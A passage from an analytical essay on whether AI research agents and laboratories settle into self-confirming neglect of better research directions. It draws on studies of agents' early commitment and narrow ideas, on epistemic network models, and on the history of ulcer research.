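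One could defend scoring crashes as zero, because an idea the executor can't implement is worthless to the laboratory for now, and a system with no penalty for crashes might propose ideas that nobody could implement. On this view, the model's judgment was correct about the only thing it could observe, which was how well an idea worked with that executor.

The problem starts when the executor improves. Suppose simple ideas always run and reach 50% accuracy, while complex ideas reach 65% when they run but run only 40% of the time. Complex ideas then score 26% on average, and the model correctly learns to avoid them. Later, the developers install an executor that runs everything, so complex ideas would score 65%. If the model proposes them only 0.1% of the time by then, it would need about 34,000 more projects, at a step size of 0.1, before they made up half of its proposals.

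This is close to a self-confirming equilibrium. The model's scores for simple ideas are accurate, but its low scores for complex ideas are out of date, and it produces almost no data that would correct them. A laboratory could reduce the risk by recording crashes separately from poor results and rerunning crashed ideas whenever it upgrades the executor. It could also start each training run from a fresh model, but it would then lose what the old one had learned.

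### What agents propose before they see results

Training can also start from a narrow set of proposals. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 research ideas in 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. They combined five language models with five ways of prompting them, including a single request and a tournament between competing hypotheses. Each idea started from five related papers. The prompts asked for novel work, and one asked for ideas "unlike anything seen before".

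Tang and Yang represented each idea and each paper as a vector, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. They then measured two kinds of distance:

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth: average distance between pairs in the same research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |

The AI ideas were more similar to one another than human papers were, and they stayed closer to their starting papers. About 90% included a method that the starting papers lacked, but only 10.5% had a new research question.

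The comparison probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. An idea that draws on five papers will tend to fall between them, which makes a collection of such ideas look narrow. The second measure used human papers that later cited at least one of the five. Papers often cite work only loosely related to their own topic, so some would be far from the starting point for reasons that have little to do with originality.

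Prompting also had mixed effects. The system that asked for ideas unlike anything seen before came closest to matching the human papers' distance from the starting literature, at 0.382. Yet its ideas were the least varied of the five systems, with a breadth of 0.541. It seems to have moved its ideas away from the starting papers but closer to one another. A stronger model didn't solve the problem either, since GPT-5.4 had the lowest breadth of the five models, at 0.518.

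This study measured only what agents proposed. No agent ran an experiment or had the chance to revise its ideas in light of results, so the study can't show that AI systems settle in a self-confirming equilibrium. It does provide some evidence about where outcome training would begin. A direction that requires a new question would start at a disadvantage, because directions that are rare at the start take a long time to recover.

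### Giving up too early

An agent that runs its own experiments can correct a poor first guess only if it tests the alternatives properly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, one on controlling a language model's persona and the other on detecting when data differ from what a model expects. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model access and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the papers graded both results and rejected them.

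Kirgis and colleagues had seen agents commit too early in practice runs, so they added a rule that an agent could not start writing its paper until it had explored for 48 hours or a second agent judged that it had explored enough. The agents still committed early. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but it tried only one, saw some basic positive results, and settled on it after five hours. In both projects, the agents dropped their most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

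The agents had dropped these hypotheses after small tests that could not have settled the question. In the A and B example, a standard test on ten trials of B would miss its advantage about 85% of the time. An agent that treats "no significant improvement" as "no improvement" would drop most of the good directions it tried. This resembles the hot stove effect, but these agents had the money and time to collect more evidence.

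The agents' own automated reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats but kept the same approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures. Two research questions are a very small sample, though, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers.

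Other evidence suggests that agents do better when something makes them persist. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested Station, an environment in which six AI agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and read one another's papers. They gave the agents the main question from each of three published machine-learning papers, withheld the findings and turned off web access. They counted how many of the findings the agents rediscovered.

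Station recovered 62.7% of the findings on average. Two other multi-agent systems with similar experiment time recovered between 14% and 21%. The models may have read some of the papers during training, but the other systems used the same families of models, so memory probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

Du and Chung had added two features to encourage persistence. A supervising agent made the others commit to a direction for at least 60 of the 300 rounds and refused almost all requests to switch. Every 50 rounds, each agent also had to review its own work as an outside expert would. With both features removed, recovery on one task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, and the average time spent on a direction fell from 67.0 to 55.5 rounds. The largest loss was in findings that required building on an earlier result. Since Du and Chung removed the features together and ran each version only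 three times, we can't tell how much each feature contributed.

A rule that forces agents to persist could also trap them in a bad direction. The review questions in Station address both this risk and the risk of switching too early. One is whether the agent is switching after a few failed experiments without understanding why they failed, or is stuck on a single kind of method. In another, the developers warn about "attractor tasks", which absorb effort but rarely lead to discoveries, such as proving that an unpromising method can't work, building more and more diagnostic tools, and making small changes to the current best method. These questions reflect the developers' experience with the agents and don't measure how often either failure occurs.

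Even with these features, the agents often kept working on the wrong things. An author of one of the original papers rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond that paper's findings, and gave 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5. On another task, many agents tried to improve a network's memory, which had a clear score, and neglected the harder question of how the network forgets. Du and Chung compare this to searching under a streetlight because it is easiest to see there.

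The number of directions an agent tries is a poor measure of exploration. An agent could spend an hour on each of 20 directions and learn less than it would by testing two of them thoroughly.

### A research loop with and without a researcher's taste

A person's preferences might push an AI system towards research directions it would otherwise ignore. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, using an automated loop that improves how a simulated four-legged robot navigates between obstacles. They scored each design by its success rate at six obstacle densities, giving the most weight to the densest.

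Zhang and colleagues' earlier loop had drifted towards small refinements of its best design. Their new loop requires a record for each experiment, with a prediction and the result that would refute it. No agent can change this record after the experiment has run. They ran the new loop twice. In one version, the agents consulted kkanbu, a program that stores a researcher's preferences and reasoning, whenever they had to choose a direction. In the other, the agents chose for themselves.

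Kkanbu did not clearly raise the scores. The version without it produced the best newly trained design, which scored 91.0, against 88.5 for the version with it. Both versions refuted roughly three quarters of their own hypotheses, and neither reverted to refining its best design.

But kkanbu did change what the agents tried. They ran five experiments on test-time adaptation (adjusting how a finished system behaves in use without retraining it) when they had kkanbu, and none among the 34 experiments they ran without it. If both versions had been equally likely to try test-time adaptation, the chance of seeing none without kkanbu would be about 2%, assuming the experiments were independent.

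Test-time adaptation worked. In one experiment, the agents added a filter that adjusts the robot's movement commands to avoid collisions, which raised an existing design's score from 87.5 to 92.4, the highest in either version. One set of agents had ignored this direction, but it proved valuable when another set tried it. This is the closest any of these studies comes to evidence of a neglected direction.

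Zhang and colleagues picked the best of five filter settings using the same obstacle densities that produced the final score, so the gain may be somewhat overstated. A different researcher operated each version, which could account for some of the difference in what the agents tried. The agents without kkanbu may also have had no view about test-time adaptation, whereas a self-confirming equilibrium requires them to have underrated it.

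The version without kkanbu also provides some of the best evidence that AI agents can correct a gap in their data by reasoning. Many of its designs learned by imitating an expert program that turned to avoid obstacles but never moved sideways in about 8.65 million recorded steps. More recordings of this expert could not have shown whether sidestepping helps. After two failed experiments, the agents worked out that the expert was the problem. They changed it to sidestep and brake, made new recordings, and trained the design that scored 91.0, 12 points above its starting point.

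Agents in about seven of the loop's 11 parallel lines of work independently reached the same diagnosis before one of them acted on it. The new recordings helped only with the right kind of controller. When the agents used similar recordings to train a design that plans a series of points for the robot to follow, its score fell to 8. The program that follows the points can't move the robot sideways, so demonstrations of braking and sidestepping taught the robot to stop. If the agents had tried only this combination, they might have concluded that sidestepping was a bad idea.

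### Whether the abandoned directions were better

A narrow search is not always a mistake. A good learner should also concentrate on a few directions once it has enough evidence that they are the best. To show harmful neglect, we would need to know what the abandoned directions were worth, and these studies mostly didn't measure that:

| Study | What the agents left behind | Evidence of its value |
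|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Complex ideas that often failed to run | None for the ideas that crashed |
| Tang and Yang | Ideas further from existing papers | None, because nobody ran the ideas |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Ambitious hypotheses | Small tests that could easily miss a real effect |
| Du and Chung | Findings that the original papers reported | Good, because human researchers had already made them |
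| Zhang and colleagues | Test-time adaptation, in the version without kkanbu | Good, but from a different kind of design and a different operator |

The human experts in Kirgis and colleagues' study said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. That suggests the hypotheses were reasonable, but human researchers often abandon their early approaches.

The last two rows show that agents can miss valuable work, but neither shows that the agents held a false belief about that work or would have kept missing it with more time. In Station, some of the findings the agents missed depended on earlier steps that they had completed, so they may have run out of rounds or lacked the ability to continue.

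Si and colleagues have published their ideas and the records of running them, so other researchers could test the abandoned ones. They could have a stronger coding agent implement pretraining ideas that crashed, then compare the results with the simple ideas on which the model converged. If one in 50 of the crashed ideas is better than the simple ones, a random sample of about 150 would have a 95% chance of including at least one better idea. Running each idea in the sample once, for 25 minutes on eight processors, would take about 500 processor-hours in total, plus some repeats to confirm any improvement. The reinforcement-learning run on the pretraining task may have used up to 29,000 processor-hours.

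## Whether many laboratories and agents correct each other

A laboratory that never tries a better research direction could still learn about it from one that does. People who expect researchers to correct themselves think this will usually happen, because a field contains many laboratories with different opinions. Those who expect the neglect to last reply that laboratories often hide or distrust each other's results, and that AI could make the laboratories' opinions more alike.

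### One shared belief or several

People in the same role all hold the same belief in a "unitary" self-confirming equilibrium, but can hold different beliefs in a "heterogeneous" one. In the heterogeneous case, each person's belief needs to be correct only about what their own choices reveal.

*Rationalizable partition-confirmed equilibrium with heterogeneous beliefs* (Fudenberg and Kamada, 2018) links the two versions to how people share information. If everyone in a role pools what they see, a unitary equilibrium results. If people see only their own results, they can keep disagreeing no matter how often they play, even if they started out identical.

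In one of their examples, potential brokers decide whether to enter a market. Entry is profitable because buyers and sellers would always negotiate efficiently. Some brokers enter and find this out, while others stay out because they wrongly expect the negotiations to go badly, so they never observe one. If all the brokers pooled their results, this split could not last.

Two laboratories could be in the same position:

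| | Belief about A | Belief about B | Direction it chooses | Success rate it sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1 | 50% | 40% | A | 50% |
| Laboratory 2 | 50% | 70% | B | 70% |

Neither laboratory sees anything that contradicts its beliefs, so laboratory 1 can keep losing 20 successes per 100 projects even though laboratory 2 has the evidence that would stop the loss.

If laboratory 2 publishes 50 results from B, 35 of them successes, laboratory 1 may change its mind. Suppose its 40% estimate for B carries the weight of ten past projects. If it trusts the published results as much as its own, the estimate rises to 65% and it switches to B. But it might suspect that laboratory 2 left out some failures, or succeeded only because it has a better team. If it therefore counts each published result as a tenth of one of its own, the estimate rises to 50%, equal to its estimate for A.

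Sharing also helps only if somebody is working on B, and nobody would be if both laboratories put it at 40%.

Experiments confirm that people can keep a false belief while others in the same role learn the truth. In *Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment*, Fudenberg and Vespa (2019) had a total of 604 students play a game for 120 rounds. A sender, who is either red or blue, chooses In or Out, and a receiver responds only if the sender chooses In. Red senders always do best with In. Blue senders do better with In only if receivers give the favourable response more than 77% of the time. By the end, receivers gave it more than 95% of the time.

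When senders kept one colour throughout, about half of the blue senders settled on Out, and almost all of these had collected very little information. When colours changed at random each round, senders saw how receivers behaved whenever they were red, and only slightly more than 30% settled on Out when blue. Fudenberg and Vespa think risk aversion could explain some of these remaining cases. By analogy, researchers who move between directions or laboratories may bring with them evidence they would have missed by staying in one place.

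### When the choosers are copies of one model

AI could remove the disagreement that makes correction possible. Suppose each of ten laboratories has an 80% chance of wrongly rating B below A. If they judge independently, there is an 11% chance that all ten neglect B. If they all follow copies of the same AI model, they share one judgment, and the chance is 80% no matter how many copies they use.

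Different models trained on the same published record would probably fall somewhere in between. If there is a 50% chance that they all inherit the same judgment of B from the record, and they otherwise judge independently, the chance that all ten laboratories neglect B is about 45%. These figures are illustrative, but models from different developers often prefer the same research directions, as an earlier section described, and AI-generated ideas overlap more than human papers do.

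Random sampling still makes copies vary in what they propose. If a model proposes B in 0.1% of its proposals, 1,000 proposals have a 63% chance of including B. This helps only if somebody tests B and tells the other copies the result. If the laboratory uses a shared research judge that rates B poorly, the judge will reject B every time.

### Networks of scientists

Even a group with varied opinions can abandon the better option together. The philosopher Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, showed this with a computer model that two economists, Bala and Goyal, had developed. The model works as follows:

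1. Every scientist knows that method A succeeds half the time, but is unsure whether method B succeeds slightly more often or slightly less often. Each starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better.
2. In each round, each scientist uses the method they currently think is better 1,000 times.
3. They see their own results and those of their neighbours in a network, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

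These scientists are greedy learners. Once they all choose A, nobody produces any more evidence about B, and the group never returns to it.

Zollman compared a complete network, in which every scientist sees everyone else's results, with sparser ones such as a cycle, in which each scientist sees only two neighbours' results. Scientists in the complete network agreed faster, but those in the cycle settled on the better method more often.

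A simpler example shows why sharing can be risky. Ten laboratories know that A succeeds half the time and think B's success rate is equally likely to be 70% or 30%. It is actually 70%. They all start with B, each run one project per round, and drop B once they know of more failures than successes.

| | Chance that all ten abandon B | Average number of laboratories that abandon B |
|---|---|---|
| They share every result | about 6% | 0.6 |
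| They share nothing | 0.02% | 4.3 |

Sharing results helps the average laboratory, but it makes all the laboratories fail together. Without sharing, at least one laboratory almost always continues with B, but the laboratories that dropped B never learn of that work. A sparse network can provide some of both advantages, because a run of bad results reaches only a few laboratories at first, and those laboratories can return to B later if they see good results from the others.

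Stubbornness can protect a group in a similar way. If the laboratories that share everything dropped B only once its failures outnumbered its successes by five, they would have well under a 1% chance of losing it. In 2010, Zollman extended his model to scientists who consider every possible success rate, and found that strong initial beliefs could also stop a group from abandoning the better method too soon. But the diversity has to be temporary. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) points out that the mechanisms that keep scientists' approaches varied can also do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory.

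Laboratories can also lose variety by copying methods. *Better than Best* models groups searching for good solutions to a complicated problem. A group can get stuck with a mediocre solution if its members always copy the best one available. If members instead copy any solution better than their own, the group stays varied for longer and examines more possibilities. This could matter if AI laboratories all adopt whatever recipe produced the latest leading model.

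### How often communication does harm

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran Zollman's model with a wider range of parameter values. Zollman had set A's success rate at 50% and B's at 50.1%. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials each per round, the cycle's advantage fell to less than two percentage points when B's rate was 51%, and to nothing when it was 52.5% or more.

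If the better method succeeds 50.1% of the time, it will have fewer than 500 successes in about 46% of batches of 1,000 trials, so it will often look worse. If it succeeds 52.5% of the time, this happens in about 5% of batches.

Larger groups also had less to gain from sparse communication. With 100 scientists and B at 50.1%, the complete network found the better method in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The cycle always found it but took 1,977 rounds. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that less communication helps only when learning is especially hard, when there are few scientists, little data per round and a small difference between the methods.

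Some AI research may fit that description. Only a few laboratories can afford the largest experiments, and each can run only a few. As the ten-laboratory example shows, a group with so little data can abandon a direction even when it is much better. However, Rosenstock and colleagues warn that we don't know which real communities resemble which models. They also think there are better remedies than restricting communication, such as having some scientists keep investigating the less promising theory.

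A related model, from *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (Kummerfeld and Zollman, 2016), supports this. Scientists in the model usually choose the method with the best average results so far, but try the other one in a small share of rounds. Rosenstock and colleagues report that in groups of eight, the cycle does better than the complete network when scientists explore in 5% of rounds, but worse when they explore in 35%. These differences shrink when the better method is easier to recognise. *The Mix Matters* similarly concludes that moving beliefs towards those of colleagues harms the group only if scientists always pursue the hypothesis they think is most likely to be true.

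Sharing results is probably safe for a group of AI agents as long as some of them keep exploring. If every agent is greedy, sharing could lead them all to drop B after the same bad run.

### The bacterial cause of ulcers

Zollman's historical example is research on peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. Bacteriologists suggested a bacterial cause in 1875, while others blamed excess acid. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Palmer published a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients that found no bacteria living in the stomach. Most researchers then worked on acid for over two decades.

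Palmer had used a stain that shows the bacterium poorly, although a better one already existed. Robin Warren saw the bacterium in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall later showed that it causes most ulcers. They won a Nobel Prize for this in 2005.

The history of ulcer treatment looks much like self-confirming neglect. Doctors correctly saw that reducing acid relieved symptoms, but they were wrong about antibiotics, which few of them tried. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success. He couldn't get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. Someone had tried the better direction, but the rest of the field didn't see or believe the evidence.

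Zollman holds that Palmer's study did so much damage because it reached and convinced so many researchers at once. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, tested this by analysing the medical literature from the decade before the study appeared, and found that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. They argue that the case therefore doesn't show harm from too much communication, and that other examples may be hard to find in the history of science.

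This weakens the evidence for Zollman's mechanism more than the evidence for lasting neglect, because researchers still abandoned the better explanation for decades, whether or not Palmer's study was the reason.

### Leaving the experiment to somebody else

Researchers may also explore too little because they hope others will do it for them. Kummerfeld and Zollman used simulations to challenge the common view that scientists do best when institutions leave them alone. They conclude that encouraging unpopular, risky science would sometimes improve the results.

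Laboratories can each lack an incentive to run a pilot that would benefit them as a group. In the earlier example, a laboratory that runs a one-year pilot in direction B gives up 0.1 successes per project. With a discount factor of 0.5, its expected later gain is only 0.05, so a laboratory working alone would not run the pilot. If three laboratories shared the result, their combined gain would be 0.15, which is more than the loss. But the laboratory that ran the pilot would still give up 0.1 and gain 0.05, so none of them would volunteer.

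More patient laboratories have a different problem. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gain is 0.45, and a laboratory working alone would run the pilot immediately. If other laboratories will publish their results, however, it would rather let one of them go first. A laboratory is willing to wait a year if it thinks there is at least a 26% chance that somebody else will run the pilot. Suppose the laboratories can't coordinate and each volunteers with the same probability, chosen so that none would gain by changing its plan:

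| Number of laboratories | Chance that at least one runs the pilot in a given year | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | none |
| 2 | 45% | 1.2 years |
| 10 | 28% | 2.5 years |

Adding laboratories makes the delay longer here, even though every one of them thinks the pilot is worthwhile.

A developer running many AI agents can avoid this problem within its own laboratory, because it pays for every experiment and benefits from every result. It could assign 50 of its 1,000 agents to B regardless of what they think of it, which a university could not easily do with its professors. Rival developers would still have a reason to wait for each other to experiment, and each might keep its results private so that the others don't benefit.

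### What has happened as scientists adopted AI

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of AI's effect on the variety of research. *Nature* has since published it, according to the University of Chicago. The study covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes computer science and mathematics to focus on people who use AI methods rather than those who develop them.

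Hao and colleagues trained a language model to recognise papers that use AI by their titles and abstracts, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts. It identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total. Scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who don't, and receive 4.84 times as many citations.

To measure variety, they turned papers into vectors, as Tang and Yang did with AI-generated ideas. They then drew samples of AI papers and of other papers, and measured how wide an area each sample covered. The AI samples covered 4.63% less in the median case, and were narrower in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

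The study compares AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI, so it doesn't show that AI has made science 4.63% narrower. Since fewer than one paper in 100 uses AI, the overall range of topics could have changed very little or even grown.

Hao and colleagues also examined why AI work is more concentrated. A topic's original impact and funding priority made almost no difference, but data availability seemed to matter a lot. They worry that scientists are moving towards topics with plenty of data and away from basic questions, such as the origins of natural phenomena, where data are scarce.

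This narrowing may be sensible, because AI tools need data and researchers can study topics with little data in other ways. The study doesn't measure the value of the topics that attract less AI work, so it can't show that they were better. Hao and colleagues also say that they can't fully establish that AI caused the differences they found. In most of these papers, people presumably chose the topic and used AI as a tool, often an older statistical method, so the study provides little evidence about what AI systems would choose for themselves.

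Papers that use AI receive nearly twice as many citations a year as other papers. If developers use citation counts to train AI models to judge research, the models could learn to favour data-rich topics that suit AI, whether or not those topics are more valuable. This is an inference, but if it is correct, every copy of such a model would share a bias that is now a habit of human scientists.

### Lock-in and the record of human science

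*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) argues that AI could keep science locked into its present approaches. It compares science to an algorithm that always takes the step with the largest immediate improvement. Such an algorithm can stop at a solution that no small change improves, although a very different solution would be better.

AI might make this worse in two ways. Models learn from a scientific record that people produced using the present approaches. AI also makes those approaches more productive, so a laboratory gives up more by leaving them. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 projects a year in either A or B, and that 50% of projects succeed in A and 70% in B. AI raises the number of projects to 300 in A, where good tools and data exist, but only to 150 in B. A now gives 150 successes a year and B gives 105, so the laboratory is right to choose A. This isn't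 self-confirming neglect, because the laboratory has no false belief about B's present value, but B may go without the tools it needs.

Mabrok says that most AI research in science reinforces existing approaches, but he doesn't measure this. Hao and colleagues found that such research concentrates in data-rich areas, which is consistent with his claim. He uses historical examples to argue that science is stuck, and it is hard to know whether the alternatives he describes would have done better overall.

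However, human science is a poor standard for AI. Mabrok describes how researchers spend years mastering existing methods, reviewers judge new work by those methods, and funders want early evidence of success. UnHerd quotes a finding by the biologist Andrey Rzhetsky and colleagues that the usual strategy for studying chemical relationships in biomedicine leads to conservative choices. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a European programme for high-risk research that boasted of major advances from 80% of its projects. The biologist Carl Bergstrom finds this ironic, presumably because truly risky projects would fail more often.

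AI agents have no careers to protect, and they learn from a record that includes directions people abandoned. Mabrok thinks they could match forgotten methods to current problems. His main example is a recent theory of how wings produce lift. The standard theory assumes that a wing has a single sharp rear edge. Haithem Taha and his colleagues developed a more general one from a 19th-century principle of mechanics that aviation pioneers could have used but didn't. Taha studied the history of mechanics for years before he had anything to publish, and an AI system could search that history much faster.

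Mabrok also claims that AI doesn't inherit the human biases that keep science locked in. This seems too strong. A model can learn from published papers that a method is unfashionable, and developers may train it further on citations or reviewers' scores, which reflect the same institutions. The model may then recommend against an abandoned direction even if its training data includes work on it.

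Revisiting abandoned directions would also cost a lot without a reliable way to choose among them. Matching 1,000 old methods with 100 open problems gives 100,000 combinations. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents a model budget of $3,000 for one research question. At that rate, testing every combination would cost $300 million. A research judge could cut this to $3 million by choosing the most promising 1%, but if it learned from the published record, it might reject the same combinations that people did. Testing a random 1% would cost the same and avoid that bias. But if 100 of the combinations were valuable, the sample would contain only one of them on average, and the agents would still have to test it well enough to recognize its value.
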